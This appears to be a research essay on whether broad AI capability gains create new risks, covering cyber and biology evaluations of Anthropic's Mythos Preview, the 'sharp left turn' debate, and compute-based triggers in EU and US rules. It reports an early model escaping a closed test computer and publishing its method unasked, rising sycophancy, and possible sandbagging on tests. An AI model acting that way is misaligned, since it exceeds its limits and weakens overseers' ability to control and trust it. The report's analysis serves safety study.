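Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress depends partly on how its contribution is measured. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the old pace to 1.8 times, slightly less than a doubling. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, and the overall pace is about 1.7 times that. At the top of METR's plausible range, where progress is three times as fast, both calculations give more than 2. METR's evidence therefore indicates that Anthropic's overall pace has about doubled, but leaves open whether AI alone has doubled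 it.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. Rodriguez reports that the company has since said, in its latest filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic cites both its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and says it is still evaluating the implications.

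## Whether broad gains create new kinds of risk

Anthropic's policy sets separate thresholds for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons, which works well if each danger depends on one ability. Some researchers worry about broad gains because a danger may depend on several abilities that improve together. They think that if two gains have the same average size, the broader one can enable harms that couldn't be predicted from the average or from any single domain.

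Suppose a model has success rates s₁ to sₙ in n skills, and H is the chance that it could bring about some harm. If H depends on one skill, the score for that skill is enough to predict it. If H depends on the average, the average is enough. The thesis holds only for harms that depend on a combination, such as the product

$$H = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n$$

The claim that broad gains create new kinds of risk is narrower than the common claim that more capable models are more dangerous, which could be true even if breadth made no difference.

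### Dangerous skills as by-products

A model trained to be a better programming assistant may also get better at breaking into computers, even without any training in attacks, because both take programming, reasoning and long independent work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic explains Mythos Preview's cyber skills this way. Anthropic (2026) also linked the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws to its coding ability when it announced Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected partners access to the model. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation without seeing the training data, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer it to saying that it trained a model to attack software.

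*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence from dozens of models. It uses the first principal component of scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks to measure each model's general capability, then tests how closely that measure correlates with scores on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The correlations below are for chat models. The paper reports them as negative because it counts hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety.

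| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Scores on graduate-level science questions had a correlation of 0.78 with general capability, so hazardous knowledge rose with general capability at least as closely as ordinary scientific knowledge did.

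However, a model that knows an answer may still be unable to carry out an attack. The sample also runs from a model with half a billion parameters to some with well over a hundred times as many. That range inflates the correlations, so they are little help in predicting whether a particular skill will improve from one frontier model to the next.

Later results mostly fit the by-product explanation. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests frontier models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that time horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months before Mythos Preview. It used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general. In biology, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.57 on virology questions with images, compared with 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 and an expert average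 of 0.22. But Mythos Preview did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one other automated biology test.

Even if the explanation is right, it gives the thesis little support. Hazardous knowledge correlated about as strongly with training compute as with general capability, so a single overall measure would have predicted the rise. Broad gains matter mainly because they suggest that the model may also have improved in untested dangerous domains.

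### Harms that need several skills

Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the components of an attack and join those components into a complete attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Epoch AI notes that two companies using the model, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, found the model could link several minor flaws into a serious one.

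Suppose a task needs four skills, and the model succeeds at each half the time. If the successes are independent, the four rates multiply.

| Change | Success rate for each skill | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 6% |
| All four skills improve | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 41% |
| One skill improves | 0.99, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 12% |

A model that becomes almost perfect at one skill can still fail at the others. But the last two rows are a fair test of the thesis only if their average gains are equal, and whether they are depends on the unit of measurement. Raising a skill's success rate from 0.50 to 0.80 multiplies its odds of success by 4. Four such gains concentrated in one skill would multiply its odds by 256, giving a success rate of 0.996, but the chance of completing the task would still be only 12%. When gains are measured in odds, the broad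 gain therefore makes the model more than three times as likely to complete the task as an equally large narrow gain does.

The benefit of breadth is much smaller when measured in percentage points. The narrow gain adds 49 points to one skill. Splitting those points equally among the four skills would raise each to about 0.62, giving a 15% chance of completing the task. Odds are the better unit for comparing gains, but someone who prefers percentage points will think breadth matters less.

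Real skills are unlikely to be independent. At the other extreme, all four skills might fail on the same difficult cases, so that the weakest skill alone determines whether the task is completed. The broad gain then raises the chance of completing the task from 50% to 80%, while the narrow gain leaves it at 50%. Breadth still matters, but it creates no new kind of risk here because the harm was already quite possible before the improvement.

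A more practical objection is that attackers can combine people and tools. If one program is good at three of the skills and a hired expert has the fourth, no single model has to be good at everything. This objection weakens the argument when the attacker is a well-organised group, but it is less convincing for somebody working alone or a model acting without a person. Biologists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic said it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session, and several independently observed that it helped most where they knew least. One warned that this impression may arise because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own subject.

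The best available test of combined skills is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones that require different skills. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. On the institute's expert-level tests of single skills, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

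| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |

An average gain of six steps took the model from never finishing to finishing almost a third of the time. *How good is Mythos?* argues that this was not a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. That is right about the size of the gain, but multiplying the success rates for each milestone predicts that a small gain can greatly change how often a model finishes. If the nine milestones were independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of attempts would require 87% success on each milestone, and finishing 60% would require 94%. With only ten attempts per model, though, the difference between three and six successes could be chance.

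The AI Security Institute's networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

These results show that a complete attack takes several skills. They are weaker evidence about broad gains, because all the skills belong to cybersecurity. A single improvement, such as getting better at keeping track of a long task, could also explain the results. Models completed more steps when they could process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, which fits that explanation.

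A more direct test would compare two models with the same average score on single-skill tests, one with even scores and the other with a serious weakness. If the model with even scores completes far more attacks, the thesis is correct for this kind of harm. The institute could run a rough version without new models by checking whether a model's weakest skill helps predict its results on the full network once its average is known.

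### Whether alignment keeps up with capability

Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour follows what its developer intends. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that a model's abilities may at some point spread to many new domains while its alignment does not. He called this the "sharp left turn".

The argument is that ability tends to carry over to new tasks, because different tasks share a lot of structure and a model that reasons badly about the world gets corrected by failure. Nothing corrects a model's goals in the same way, because a model with the wrong goal can still succeed. Developers can therefore train good behaviour only in situations they can foresee, and a sudden broad gain takes the model into many others. Soares compared this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants. People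 became able to build rockets, which evolution never selected for, and they also invented contraception, which lets them avoid having descendants.

Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the comparison doesn't work. He argues that human abilities leapt ahead because culture let each generation keep what the last had learned, and that AI development has no similar untapped source of progress. Developers also train a model's behaviour directly, which evolution could not do with humans. This is a good reason to doubt that the turn must be sharp, but the premise about goals could be true even if progress were gradual.

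*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates claims that people tend to treat as one. Abilities could spread to many domains gradually or all at once, and existing alignment methods might fail either way. The threat model therefore depends on abilities spreading broadly, while how suddenly they spread mainly affects how much time people have to respond.

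Ren and colleagues list the idea that capability generalises further among intuitive arguments that people should test instead of trusting, and some of their own results bear on it. General capability had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on a test of moral knowledge and −0.67 with resistance to sycophancy. More capable models therefore knew more about right and wrong but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. They were also somewhat easier to trick into harmful answers. These findings fit Soares's premise about goals, but they come from 2024 models, and better training has since changed some of this behaviour.

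Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released by almost every available measure, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Suppose a new model takes harmful actions a tenth as often per task as the old one, but people give it five times as many tasks and each harmful action does four times the damage. The expected harm doubles, even if alignment generalises as well as capability does.

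Anthropic saw some serious failures in early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a closed computer and contact the researcher. It succeeded, then published details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic believes such actions were reckless attempts to finish a task, not signs of a hidden goal, and it saw no equally severe case in the final version. Soares disagrees about what the improvement means, saying in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic trained away visible warning signs only superficially.

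Outsiders can't settle that disagreement from behaviour alone, because both explanations predict a better-behaved final model. However, Anthropic admits it didn't know how risky the early versions were when staff began using them. Its automated tests could not easily reproduce long working sessions on computers connected to a network. That supports a modest version of the argument, that a model can end up in situations its developer has not yet tested because of its abilities.

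The evidence from the next model, Claude Mythos 5, is mixed. Anthropic judged it slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and about as aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, but it had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Two successive models are too few to show that alignment is falling behind capability.

### Several thresholds crossed at once

Breadth could also matter because evaluators have limited time. Each dangerous domain needs its own tests and specialists, and a broad gain can bring a model close to several thresholds in one release. Suppose a team needs two months to investigate each threshold, and a developer releases a model every two months. The team can keep up if four thresholds are crossed one release at a time. But if the first release crosses all four, the team needs eight months to investigate them, and by then the developer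 has released several newer models.

Separate teams can work at the same time, which removes the queue in this example, but they may still compete for access to the model, computing power and the attention of the people who make the final decision. A developer can also wait. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before staff began using Mythos Preview widely, the first time it had done so, and later kept the model from general release. A queue is therefore less likely to become dangerous if developers are willing to slow down.

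Some of Anthropic's tests are already too easy for Mythos Preview. The model solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic ran from the Cybench benchmark, on every attempt. It also outperformed top human performers on the automated research tasks that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models were far from a threshold. To decide whether the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model, including a survey of 18 staff. Anthropic says that its judgments increasingly depend on opinion instead of easily interpreted results, and that late in the process it found oversights that could have made it underestimate the model.

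Independent evaluators had similar trouble. Only six tasks in the AI Security Institute's time-horizon suite would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on the text it could process. The institute keeps that limit partly because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The institute's earlier results were out of date when it received a newer version of the model.

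A large gain in cybersecurity alone would also have saturated the cybersecurity tests, so these problems don't show that breadth caused the strain. The research tasks are better evidence, because Anthropic ran out of reliable tests in two areas at once. In biology, its tests could still distinguish the model from leading experts.

### Uneven results in biology

The evidence so far suggests that dangerous skills in biology have not advanced much like those in cybersecurity, so general improvement may not raise every dangerous skill together. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with about 7% of those without it. The difference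 was not statistically significant.

The group with AI had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. This is compatible with a small benefit that disappears when a person must complete several tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial probably would not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. It is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but we can infer little from it about models released a year later.

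Anthropic tests for two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons of these kinds. It reaches the higher level if it can help expert teams create new ones far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview had reached the lower level and applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not reached the higher level.

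More than a dozen specialists rated how much the model would help, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it 4. The specialists said the model summarised research well but favoured needlessly complicated plans and often failed to challenge a user's mistaken assumptions.

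In another trial, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a long laboratory protocol. Graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

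The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, so its result is not fully comparable with the others. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Even the best protocol had two critical failures.

The arithmetic of combined skills applies here too. If failures occurred independently and at random, an average of 4.3 per protocol would leave about 1% of protocols with none, an average of 1.8 would leave 17%, and an average of 0.5 would leave 61%. Steady improvement could therefore make little practical difference for several releases and then a large one. Someone with a flawless protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experts.

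That remaining work probably explains much of the contrast with cybersecurity. A model can carry out every step of an attack on a computer network itself and get immediate feedback on each one. In biology, a person has to do the physical work, and results take longer. If someone succeeds at the laboratory work only 5% of the time, advice can't raise their overall chance of success above 5% unless it improves that work.

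Two months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the higher biological threshold either, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups without safeguards in place. Mythos 5's cyber scores were again the company's best. The recent gains therefore cover several kinds of work on a computer but don't yet extend equally to every dangerous field.

### New, earlier or more severe

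A risk is new in kind if the harm was not possible before or happens in a way that existing precautions were not designed for. Otherwise, a gain may bring an expected harm sooner or make a familiar one worse.

The evidence is strongest for known risks arriving sooner. People have been breaking into company networks for decades, and the AI Security Institute had been tracking AI systems' steady progress towards doing the same. Mythos Preview exceeded the institute's trend, and GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack at about the same time. Defenders lost some months of preparation, but they were already preparing for this kind of attack.

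There is also fair evidence that broad gains make risks more severe. A model that can complete an attack alone reduces the need for skilled people, whose shortage currently limits how many attacks a group can attempt. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same ability helps defenders, so the effect on total harm depends on how quickly they fix the flaws it finds.

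The case for a new kind of risk is weaker. The best candidate is serious damage that a model causes without being told to, like the unrequested publication during Anthropic's test. A less capable model might behave just as recklessly without being able to do much harm, and a specialised hacking program would do nothing until someone ran it. The danger requires technical skill, the ability to work unsupervised for a long time, and poor judgment about limits. A model's separate scores could reveal that combination, which an average could hide. But the known cases show only that such accidents are possible, and no published comparison shows that a broader gain makes them more likely than a narrower gain of the same average size.

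## What should trigger a safety review

Whether or not breadth itself adds danger, governments and developers have to decide which new models to examine closely, because a thorough review takes specialists and often months of work. They could start a review when training compute passes a fixed amount, when a general index such as the ECI passes a fixed score, or when a model does well on tests of a dangerous field such as biology. The choice matters a great deal for these three imaginary models:

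- A large model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train but scores only 150 on the ECI, the same as GPT-5, at a time when the best score is 173. It is unremarkable in biology and cybersecurity.
- A small model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 168 after improving in every domain. It can carry out serious cyberattacks.
- A biology model took 2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly all of it spent on genetic and protein sequences. It could help design a dangerous pathogen, but it can't write text, so it has no ECI score.

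Suppose the index trigger covers any model within 10 points of the best score.

| Trigger | Large model | Small model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Review | Missed | Missed |
| ECI score of at least 163 | No review | Review | Missed |
| Tests in biology and cybersecurity | No danger found | Danger found | Danger found |

The domain tests give the right answer every time, but only because all three models were tested. Good tests are too expensive to run on every model, so someone still needs a cheaper way to choose which models to test. Domain tests also miss any danger in a field that nobody has thought to test.

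### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including safety evaluations, incident reports and protection against theft. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission with amendments to July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

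To designate a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists these as the number of parameters, the quantity and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities, its reach among businesses and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a widely used model could qualify without a large training run.

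A developer can challenge the presumption about compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and it can argue in the same notice that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The developer of the large model would have a reasonable case, since 23 points is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it notifies the developer of its decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

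The small model is harder for the Commission to identify. It may well have high impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. But Article 51 gives no benchmark score that would establish this, so the Commission would have to notice the model and act.

The EU's way of counting compute might help, because a recital in the Act (a passage that guides its interpretation) includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. If generating the small model's training data with a larger model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold.

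### The legal meaning of generality

These rules may not cover the biology model at all, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, requires a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission can't designate a model outside this definition, however dangerous it is.

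Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines set the figure at 10²² FLOP, and that models limited to narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, don't count even if they pass the threshold. A model below 10²³ FLOP can still count if it is general enough. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

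The Commission says 10²³ FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. By the 6ND formula, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 29 billion parameters. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP therefore covers models of very different sizes, and neither calculation measures how many tasks a model can do.

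Generality here describes the finished model, not the improvement. A general-purpose model that improves only in chemistry is still general-purpose, and improving in every domain does not by itself change a model's legal status. The European Commission's FAQ sets no minimum number of domains and no measure of evenness across domains.

Anyone who adapts an existing model usually doesn't take on the original developer's duties. Under the guidelines, those duties apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore turn a general model into a specialised biology model with a modest amount of extra training, without taking on those duties. The original developer still has its duties, but it may have tested the model before the specialised version existed.

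### The higher threshold in the United States

American law has generally set a threshold ten times as high. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered the biology model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

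California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, kept the 10²⁶ threshold but has no lower one for biology. As enacted, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Only a model designed for generality of output counts as a foundation model, so the law would not cover the biology model either. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

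Of the three imaginary models, then, the California definition covers only the large one, which is the least dangerous.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Before training starts, a developer can calculate a model's training compute from its design and the amount of data, so a regulator can require protection against theft while the model is still in training. A test score comes too late for that. Companies that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer also can't easily evade the rule, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model.

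Training costs also rise with compute, so a compute threshold spares most universities and small firms. A 2024 estimate put the computing cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶.

Heim and Koessler consider compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They therefore think that passing a compute threshold should lead to reporting and tests, and that the test results should determine which lasting safeguards a developer needs.

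Their recommendation to count only pretraining compute is now outdated. They made it partly because later training usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, for the large models that they knew of. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so a count limited to pretraining could miss much of what makes a model capable. The broader counts used in the EU and California handle this better.

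### The case against compute

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the thresholds are likely to fail. No government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at a given scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, increase with model size but already occur in models far below either threshold.

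She also points out that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the 6ND formula gives 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, or about five times as much. The example still supports Hooker's argument, because the model trained with less compute was better.

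Extra computation after training is a more serious problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might match models above it if users let it reason for long enough. Regulators could count this compute too, but then a model's legal status would depend on how people use it. The effect has limits, since an old model may not benefit from 100,000 times as much reasoning.

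A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two opposite ways. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, so the threshold would have to be lowered to catch it. But developers are using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

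Heim and Koessler argue that the EU threshold should follow the frontier, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The amendments of July 2026 left the threshold at 10²⁵, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that they didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

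Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than it first appears, since both sides reject compute as the only measure of risk. Hooker's evidence is strong against using a compute threshold to declare models safe, because the small model falls below it. Her evidence is weaker against using compute to decide who must report a training run in advance, because none of the alternatives she suggests is available that early.

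### Problems with an index as the trigger

An index would catch the small model, but developers supply many of its scores. They currently have a commercial reason to report high scores. If a high score led to a costly review, a company just below the limit would have a reason to leave out its best results or train the model to do badly on the chosen tests. Heim and Koessler warn that developers could use both tactics on capability tests in general. An independent tester could choose and run the benchmarks, but would need access to unreleased models.

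Measurement error would cause disputes even if everyone were honest. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro was about 5 points wide, which is equivalent to more than four months of progress. A developer whose model scored one point above the limit could reasonably argue that the model's true score was below the limit.

An index can also hide a dangerous gain in a single domain. Suppose it averages ten domains equally, and a model gains 40 points in biology and none elsewhere. The average rises by 4 points, which could easily pass for a routine update. Reporting the domains separately solves this problem, but then the biology score triggers the review rather than the index.

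Regulators would also have to choose whether a fixed score or an off-trend gain should trigger a review. Steady progress can bring a model to a dangerous level too. GPT-6 Astra stayed close to the ECI trend while setting records in cybersecurity and other fields, so a trigger based only on off-trend gains would have missed it.

### How company frameworks changed

AI companies' early safety frameworks used effective compute to decide when to run new tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after each fourfold increase, OpenAI's draft from the same year after each twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch improvements from later training.

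If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a twofold increase takes about three months, a fourfold increase six and a sixfold increase eight. On the growth account used earlier, a fourfold increase corresponds to about 7 points on the ECI. These rules were therefore close to a trigger based on the index, since companies infer effective compute partly from performance. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute suitable for use inside companies but not for regulation, because outsiders lack the information to check it.

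Companies then gave more weight to capability thresholds in separate domains. OpenAI's 2025 framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind calls its equivalents critical capability levels. Anthropic also divides its policy by domain. A model that is strong only in biology can therefore need stricter safeguards even if its overall score is ordinary.

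Anthropic uses the AECI's trend only as one piece of evidence about whether research has reached its twofold threshold. The trend would make a poor automatic trigger because the slope ratio depends heavily on the chosen break date. For biological risk, Anthropic relies on specialists' ratings and protocol-writing trials instead.

### What a combined rule would look like

Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use compute to choose which models to test, then use the test results to choose which safeguards to require. They suggest that regulators could also filter by number of users. Under this proposal, regulators would clear the large model after testing it, but they would never test the small model or the biology model unless another filter caught them.

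Hooker instead proposes ranking models on an index of several risk measures and giving the top 5 to 10% each year extra scrutiny. Regulators could rank biology models separately. This could catch both dangerous models, and safety institutes would know roughly how many reviews to expect. But the number of reviews wouldn't depend on how many models are dangerous. If a government ranks 200 models and reviews the top 10%, it reviews 20 even if all are harmless, and it misses at least 20 if 40 are dangerous.

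A regulator could combine parts of these proposals by requiring domain tests for any model that passes a compute threshold, scores close to the frontier on an independently run index, or was trained mainly on biological data and passes a lower compute threshold. All three hypothetical models would then be tested, but only the two dangerous ones would need further safeguards.

The biological condition would be the hardest to set. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds work for biology, because data quality matters more there and specialised tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to catch dangerous tools could also cover many university laboratories. A short biology test, the kind of measure Hooker recommends for risks that governments can name in advance, would target the danger more directly, but it could be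 run only after the model exists.
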